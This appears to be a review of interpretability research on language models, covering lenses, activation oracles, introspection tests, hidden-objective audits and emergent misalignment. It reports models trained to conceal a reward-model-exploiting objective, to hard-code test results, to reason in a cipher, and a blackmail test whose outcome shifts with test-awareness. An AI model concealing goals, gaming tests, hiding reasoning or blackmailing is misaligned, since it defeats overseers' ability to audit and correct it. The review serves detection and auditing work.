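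They don't think the evidence establishes either of the stronger claims. A method that selects directions for their effect on output will tend to find influential ones, and each could be influential in a different way. The specialised attention heads are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but those scores are averages, and the heads might carry only parts of J-space. Gurnee's team also hasn't identified what puts a concept into J-space in the first place, which would be the most direct evidence of a single system. Reading intermediates depends little on the stronger claims, though, because it can work as long as the model keeps some of its working values in directions the lens can find.

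### Tests on open models

Nanda expresses no strong opinion on the workspace analogy, but he is convinced that models store intermediate values in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. His team had an advance draft and reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller number of prompts is a limited handicap, because in Anthropic's tests a J-lens from just ten prompts already did better than the logit and tuned lenses.

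Qwen's results didn't fully match Claude's. For some prompts, changing the intermediate and changing the answer worked about equally well at the same layers in Qwen, whereas in Claude changing the intermediate took effect at earlier layers. For those prompts, it is harder to rule out that Qwen's direction for "France" works partly because it overlaps with the one for "Paris".

The team also tried a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end processors and gave reasonable scores, although the team didn't check them closely. Readouts for other open models are available on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and don't know whether small ones have an equally rich J-space.

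Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens, and after the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the readout, followed by "song" or "poem". The same tokens appeared on crossword clues and other ambiguous text, and less often on Wikipedia articles. Steering against them made the model worse at working out the context. The results are preliminary, and the tokens may only indicate that a sentence is ambiguous. Still, the results suggest that what a J-lens can show depends partly on which phrases have their own token.

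Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses about unusual behaviour. He expects it to miss important concepts and to produce many false positives.

### Concepts without a token

The J-lens has no vector for a word that the model splits into pieces. It can show at best "phot" for "photosynthesis". For "blackmail" it shows "black", which a reader could easily mistake for the colour. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words.

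Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before the word. The vector for a word *w* is

*t_w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (*μ_w* − *μ*)

where *μ_w* is the average activation at the end of the passages for *w*, and *μ* is the average for all words. This is the difference-in-means calculation used for the emotion vectors, with one addition. The table Σ records how much activations vary along each direction and how the variations go together, and dividing by it reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot for any reason. If the difference is (2, 1), and the two numbers vary independently with variances of 4 and 1, the result is (0.5, 1). The small constant λ keeps the division stable.

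On 126 prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well with single tokens and much worse with longer words, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens is trained on passages where the model is about to write the word. This makes it more like the tuned lens, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips the intermediate and shows the answer. Some irrelevant words also came up so often that the team had to filter them out.

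The oracle lens produces whole phrases. Training rewards a model for proposing phrases whose vectors together reconstruct the activation. In the blackmail test, the phrases at one word of an email's sign-off included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him", which are far easier to interpret than "black". The method requires fine-tuning two additional models, and the phrases explained only 31% of the variance in a rescaled version of the activations. A fluent phrase is also more persuasive than a list of tokens, although neither proves what the model uses.

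Even a complete vocabulary would leave out how concepts relate to each other. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which number belongs to which animal. Some readouts make no sense, and the team hasn't measured how often this happens.

A model can also use information that does not appear in the readout. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. But the top readouts contained no numbers at any position. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same kind of text.

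## Asking a model to describe its own activations

Some researchers train language models to describe activations in prose, which can express how concepts relate, unlike a lens's list of words. Others add a known concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Both methods rely on text written by a language model, which can be plausible but false.

### Moving an activation into another prompt

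*Patchscopes* (2024) set out the basic method. Researchers run a model on one prompt and save the activation at a chosen position and layer. They run a second prompt, such as "Tell me about x", and replace the activation at "x" with the saved one. If the saved activation came from the last token of "Michael Jordan", the model might describe a basketball player. The logit lens is a special case in which researchers copy the activation straight to the last layer of the same run.

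Ordinary training never gives a model a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so Pan and colleagues trained a model to describe activations with a method called LatentQA. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The activation comes from a model that has just read a prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, designed to give it some attribute. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

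### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of about a million examples:

- questions about a chatbot's instructions, taken from the LatentQA data
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the text the activations came from, which requires no labels

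An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it describes. Its prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, the software rescales the activation *v* to the length of the placeholder's own vector *h* and adds it:

*h′* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation of (0, 20) is rescaled to (0, 5) and added to *h*, giving (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

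The main tests used models with secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method and about 5% for always guessing the same one of the 20 words. In another test, a Llama model followed instructions hidden in an encoded string. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that needs no access to activations did better than the oracle.

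Newer decoders use different inputs and training data. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one decoder for several models. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe by Choi and colleagues that feeds activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B to the oracle. Three-quarters of the training examples involve modelling the user or predicting nearby text, and 5% involve predicting the next step in a chain of thought.

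### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. A decoder could recover the gist of that text and answer as any reader would, or give the most likely answer for that kind of text. Either answer could be correct without revealing anything the model had worked out.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this possibility in two ways. In the first, a language model that saw only the input text did as well as the decoders, or better, on a common set of tests, so those tests can't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the text. In the second, one model reconstructed the text from a single activation and another answered questions about the reconstruction. This two-step method matched Patchscopes on half of the tasks.

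A better test needs an answer that is in neither the text nor the decoder's own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only "My name is" and a name. They asked the oracle, which came from the original model and had never seen these facts, about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for untrained decoders, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore recover some information from the activations that isn't in the text.

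The oracles also miss most of the facts that the models can recall, since the fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. Part of the gap may arise because a model that has processed only a person's name has not yet retrieved their favourite food, so the activations don't contain it.

Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test of released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough removes random guesses, but not a wrong guess that the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies the opposite error, in which oracles fail to name a concept that the activation contains.

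### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Oracles need training questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement by training two models together at Anthropic. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. As in a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, but this method represents the activation in English instead of dictionary features. The reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the original activations.

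In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and was about to write a rhyming line. The description of its activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions. Steering Claude with the difference between these activations made "mouse" and "house" the most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, but it is much better evidence than the description alone because the edited description correctly predicted a change in behaviour.

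The descriptions also contain false details. For example, a description for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

An accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. Suppose texts about dogs give the activation (1, 0) and texts about cats give (0, 1). If the verbaliser writes "cat" for the first and "dog" for the second, and the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it will reconstruct both activations perfectly from false descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that jointly trained pairs consistently developed private codes of this kind in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Anthropic's training makes a complete swap unlikely, because both models start from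 summaries in ordinary English and the verbaliser is penalised for drifting away from readable text, but smaller distortions could remain.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Descriptions from his method matched the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation without containing much useful information about it.

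The problem of guessing from the text applies here as well. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control in which Qwen3-8B is prompted to name an essay writer's native language from the English essay and, separately, from descriptions of its activations. The control uses 32 phrasings of the question, so that a failure caused by one badly worded prompt isn't taken as evidence that the knowledge is hidden.

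### Decoding reasoning written in a cipher

Descriptions are easier to check when the researchers know exactly what the model was reasoning about. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet ("Paris" becomes "Cnevf"). They then tried to recover the reasoning without using the cipher.

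The test had 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. Fang and Marks applied the logit lens to each token of the encoded reasoning and dropped repeated words. A small language model turned the remaining words into a readable paragraph, and a larger one graded that paragraph against the true reasoning. The lens was most accurate around layer 58, where the top token was often the English word the model was about to write in encoded form. Keeping only high-scoring tokens improved the paragraphs significantly.

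The model that writes the paragraph might invent plausible reasoning from a few scattered words. To control for this, the researchers also had the grader compare transcripts from two randomly chosen questions. The best paragraphs did much better than this baseline. Because all the questions have nearly the same form, a paragraph has to get the particular person or state right to do that.

ROT-13 is an easy case. The model learned the cipher from light fine-tuning on its own English reasoning, so it probably kept reasoning in English and translated near the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge that a code developed during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English so neatly.

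### Adding a concept and asking about it

Researchers who inject a concept into a model's activations know what the model should report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first reported in 2025. Lindsey made a contrast vector for each of 50 words by recording Claude's activation after "Tell me about" and the word, then subtracting the average activation for other words. He told Claude that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, added one of the vectors to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

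A trial counted as a success only if Claude said yes, coherently named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes trials in which Claude could have inferred the injection from seeing the concept in its own writing. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, but with that many trials the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

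Several controls address simpler explanations:

- The vectors might make Claude say yes to anything, but they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions.
- Claude might claim a detection only to get a chance to mention the concept. When the prompt offered it a free choice of topic if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.
- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then they led to a reported injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

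Lindsey also tested Claude without asking it about injections. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense, and Claude then called it an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that Claude judges whether it meant to say something partly from its earlier activations, not only from whether the word fits the text.

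### Open models notice more than they can name

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two very large open models. They excluded incoherent replies and report the rates by layer:

| Model | Detected an injection, best layer | Named the concept, best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
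| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Claude's 20% required a correct name, so the naming rates are the ones to compare with it. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". If Qwen could partly read the injected concept, its wrong names should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

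Even detection depends on the layer. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better layers, it said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often about its own injections at that layer, so some of the effect remains after this control, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

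In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector before asking the question, so Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect the injection only through the internal states saved from earlier tokens. At first, the probability of a yes answer was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%.

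This model reached its best accuracy, 84%, with a vaguely worded question and meaningless filler text, so its results don't show that the explanatory document taught it to introspect. Of two larger models given the document, Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% accuracy, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75% to 38%.

The logit lens showed a strong "yes" around layer 60 of Qwen's 64 layers, which faded before the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found features soon after the injection layer that respond to the injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce the default answer of no. If the early features are too weak to suppress the gates, a model can detect the injection and still answer no.

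### Introspection or a response to anything odd

In these experiments, something is odd only on trials where the model's activations were altered, so a model could pass by noticing only that something is odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the original test, but they often reported these prompts as injections too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

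This is a serious problem for the claim that models monitor their own activations, but less of one for the weaker claim that an internal change can affect a report without first appearing in the text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. The disagreement is partly about how much "introspection" should imply. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, so their result doesn't show how it would have done with the extra trials.

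### Which part of a concept can a model report?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether J-space has a special role in what Claude says about its activations. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" at every position, Claude answered "Rugby".

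They then split ordinary contrast vectors for such concepts in two. One part was the best approximation using 16 J-lens vectors, which contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The other part was everything left over. Across 14 categories, they measured how often each kind of swap put the substitute among Claude's five most likely answers, having chosen substitutes that weren't already in the top ten:

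| What the researchers swapped | Substitute in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder's small effect also seems to depend on J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values in every layer, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into J-space, the 5% fell to zero. Similarly, when they injected thoughts, Claude reported the J-space part nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector but rarely reported the remainder, even at several times the strength.

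The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so rescaling made it several times larger relative to the remainder than it normally is. The result therefore shows that J-space directions have much more effect for their size, but not that the small part has more effect than the rest in ordinary use. Some advantage was also likely because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on output words, and the test measures an output word.

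## Testing for goals in models trained to have them

Researchers can use stories about desperate people to find a direction in a model's activations that represents desperation. Goals are harder to label, because a goal is a tendency to choose certain outcomes across many situations, and a single text rarely shows which goal produced it. For example, a model whose goal is to help its user may write the same banana bread recipe as one whose goal is to score well with a grader.

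Suppose a feature is active on texts about winning a grader's approval. It may only represent the topic, in which case it would also be active on a research paper about graders. It may represent what somebody else wants, such as a student in a story who flatters a biased teacher. Or it may affect the model's own choices, even when nobody has mentioned grading. To test for this effect, researchers have to change the feature in an unrelated situation and see whether the model chooses differently. One direction might also have more than one of these roles, as the "desperate" vector did for Kyle and for Claude playing Alex.

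Even a representation of the model's own preference doesn't always determine what it does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make choices with no agreed right answer, such as between better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then forced its reply to begin with the option it had rejected. The J-lens showed "BUT" right after the forced choice, far more strongly than when they forced the option Claude preferred. Claude still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases.

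### The hidden-objective audit

Researchers can get around the lack of labels by training a goal into a model and seeing whether other people can find it. They call such a model a model organism. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic made one that exploits reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They trained it to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

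Teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The study compared black-box access, which allows only prompts and replies, with white-box access, which includes the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams did so by inspecting active SAE features, although SAEs were only one of several techniques in the study. The audit is good evidence that features can help people find an objective they haven't been told. Four teams and one model are too few to show how often features would help, and people who know the answer can't repeat the test.

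### Replacing the teams with an agent

AuditBench makes the test repeatable by having a language model run it. Sheshadri's team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model, usually with one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

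The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The best tool, which needed no access to internals, had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text. It raised the success rate to 58.0%. The five white-box tools helped only in some conditions. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. With stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

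SAEs added little on average, but they helped considerably with one group of models, which were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

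In another case, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the model's hidden behaviour, which was to hard-code the expected test results when it couldn't solve a problem. The features were for the right topic, but the agent still had to work out how the model would behave on such problems.

An audit can also fail because the model barely shows the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Seven passed its test, which required a model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. The main AuditBench results use the Llama models, all of which showed their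 behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did.

### Persona vectors

Character traits are easier to study than goals, because a prompt can bring them out. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method:

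1. Write one instruction that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer a set of questions under each instruction, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
3. Have another model score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that miss the threshold on either.
4. Calculate a difference-in-means vector from the remaining answers, as for the emotion vectors.

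*Concept Influence* (2026) credits Chen's team with showing that persona vectors can identify training data that will give a model a particular trait. This can be done before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at 17 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The first usable ones appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector at the end of pretraining. During pretraining the model had no assistant character, so the researchers had to extract the "evil" vector from text about a malicious person called Alex. An "evil" vector therefore shows that a model can represent an evil character, which almost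 any model trained on fiction should be able to do. To learn whether the model is disposed to act like one, researchers need to measure how active the vector is when nobody has asked the model to be evil.

Failing to find a vector is also weak evidence that the model lacks one. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method can't extract some directions, but that researchers can recover them using a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model.

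### Features for a misaligned persona

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause. They got the same effect by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

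The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest of the ten was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Several others were related to sarcasm.

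Subtracting these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is more informative than the finding that steering with them makes GPT-4o misbehave, because steering was part of how they were selected. But no single feature accounts for the whole change. Steering with "toxic persona" produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while other features did cause errors. Ordinary training on a few hundred correct examples was also enough to restore good behaviour.

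The change in the "toxic persona" feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers started to appear when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The OpenAI team suggests using such features as an early warning. That is reasonable, but the result at 5% could also be a false alarm, since that model never misbehaved in these tests. A model that had learned to cheat at programming provides better evidence for early warning. Its "toxic persona" feature was also more active despite a 0% score on the main test, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

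The researchers acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and compared models separated by only a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the training data, not the test prompts, "toxic persona" and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But when steering, they would still have needed to know what misbehaviour to look for.

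In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether a model needs such directions to become misaligned. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, so the answer's wording can't explain the difference in activations. He then removed the resulting directions throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the removal may have blocked that learning itself and not just its spread to other subjects. The result also comes from one author and one model.

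### J-lens readings of trained-in aims

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the model from the 2025 audit, at the point where it starts its reply. Some prompts touched on one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Others asked about the model itself or were unrelated, such as "What is 17 times 23?" "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared in a version trained without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the model trained with it.

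They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and compared four stages of its training on 40 ordinary coding requests. One asked for a program to check credit card numbers. They forced the reply to begin with "I" and looked for words about deception in the readout. They found essentially none in the version with no training on cheating. In the other three, the readout for the credit card request included "secretly", "trick" and "fraud".

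Training clearly had a detectable effect on both models, but the effect could reflect a topic they learned about rather than a goal. In the second model, the "secretly" readings were already substantial after it had only read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat in practice. But the readings grew stronger when the model learned to cheat and weaker after later safety training, as expected if they partly tracked the disposition to cheat. A useful control for the audit model would be a version that learns the same facts about biased reward models but never learns to exploit them.

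Nanda was very impressed by the "reward" and "bias" result, because the objective had been hard to find and these words would have suggested it to an investigator. He was less impressed by "secretly" and "trick", because he suspects that emergent misalignment is easy to detect anyway. He also warned that this kind of training can keep its narrow subject active in the model all the time. That could explain why "reward" appears on a multiplication problem.

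### When steering changes the words first

The final version of Sonnet 4.5 usually recognises the blackmail scenario as a test. When Gurnee's team removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs with blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

Nanda cautions that results like this are less reliable when the model writes a long answer during the intervention. As with steering towards "wait" or "desperate", the effect could come entirely from the words the model writes, since a model that has written that it is being tested will reason differently from one that hasn't.

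He still expects some real effect, because Claude never blackmailed in the about 50 unaltered runs where it didn't mention a test. If leaving out the words were all that mattered, three or four of those runs should have ended in blackmail. The sample is small, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Experiments that measure a single token, such as the choice between "A" and "B" in the emotion study, avoid the problem because the model writes nothing before that token.

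The same team trained an aim into Claude Haiku 4.5 indirectly. They interrupted it mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. It then behaved better on tasks without interruptions, and the J-lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honest" during those tasks. Removing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement. This result goes further than the "reward" readings because it links the words in the readout to the model's behavior. Nanda's caution applies here too, since Haiku was writing freely with the directions removed.

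### An informal test on silent hints

A commenter on Nanda's review described a test of the J-lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that follows hints in its prompt without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting when the model had done this, compared with 0.690 for a baseline based only on word frequencies in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so by that standard the lens did not outperform the baseline.

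As a control, the reader ran the lens on prompts without hints, using the labels from the hinted versions. The score was 0.591 (uncertainty range 0.532 to 0.659), which the reader called chance. But if the score is an AUC, the whole range is above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so part of the 0.746 may come from something other than hint-following. This is one person's report in a comment, so it deserves much less weight than the published studies.

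### Planted goals and goals from ordinary training

Tests on model organisms help predict performance elsewhere only if planted goals resemble natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens.

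The same quirk was often much easier to find after one kind of training than after another, but no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to find. Mixing the quirk into the model's normal training on preferred and rejected answers was the most realistic method, and it often made quirks harder to find than adding them afterwards. Quirks were generally harder still to find in a model that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The SAEs gave so little signal that the team left them out of the main results.

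Training a quirk into a model can also make the quirk harder to detect, because crude training damages the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models from the same project. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and more of their ability to hold a conversation (0.61). A tool's success rate on planted goals is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on its success rate elsewhere.

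Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that naturally occurring goals are harder to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while ordinary training might spread a goal more widely. The results from the more realistic training method are consistent with this, but they come from models with about a billion parameters and from quirks that are closer to habits than to goals, such as mentioning submarines whenever the navy comes up. The audit model is a better stand-in because it pursued one aim through many unrelated behaviours, but its designers still chose that aim and deliberately trained the model to have it.

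## Tracing the circuits that lead to an answer

A lens can show "spider" in the middle layers and "8" near the end without showing which earlier features produced "spider" or how "spider" led to "8". Circuit tracing tries to identify these connections, usually for one prompt at a time. Anthropic published its version in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model.

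### A copy of the model built from features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activation that it reads. A transcoder reads what enters a feed-forward block and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the block's calculation. Ameisen's team uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

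strengths at layer *ℓ*: *a_ℓ* = JumpReLU(*E_ℓ x_ℓ*)

rebuilt output at layer *ℓ*: *ŷ_ℓ* = *D*₁→*ℓ* *a*₁ + *D*₂→*ℓ* *a*₂ + … + *D_ℓ*→*ℓ* *a_ℓ*

Here *x_ℓ* is the residual stream, and *E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder weights. JumpReLU keeps a strength if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training balances error against sparsity, as for a sparse autoencoder, but the target is the blocks' real output. The sparsity penalty also levels off for strong features, which should reduce shrinkage.

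The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 22%. In a smaller 18-layer model, the team replaced every feed-forward block with the best transcoder and let the copy run by itself. Its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy, but a copy that disagrees this often is still a poor guide to the original. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study:

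1. They run the prompt through the original model and record the active features, the attention patterns and the scaling factors used in normalisation.
2. They subtract each rebuilt feed-forward output from the real one and add the difference back as a fixed error term.
3. They calculate how much each feature, error term and input token adds to every later feature and to the output. The result is an attribution graph.
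4. They prune the graph to the parts with the most influence on the output.
5. They group similar features by hand, then change those features in the original model to check whether the graph predicted the effect.

After the second step, the copy's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the third step simple. One feature's contribution to another is its strength times the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2. If a feature for naming a capital contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes 0.3, the total is 3.5. With a threshold of 3, the "Austin" feature is active. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 1.5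 and the "Austin" feature would be off.

A short prompt can produce millions of such connections. To prune them, the team scores each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output. In one example, a loose setting kept 236 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features explain all the important inputs. The default setting kept 55 nodes, with a score of 0.70. The diagrams in the papers are simpler still because the researchers show only the part they consider interesting.

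### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

The attribution graph contains two routes to the answer "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital, activated by the word "capital", to activate features for saying "Austin". The other route goes directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping the Texas features.

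Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by pushing groups of features to negative values in Claude itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The Texas features alone are therefore not enough to produce "Austin", which is evidence that they are not just another representation of the answer.

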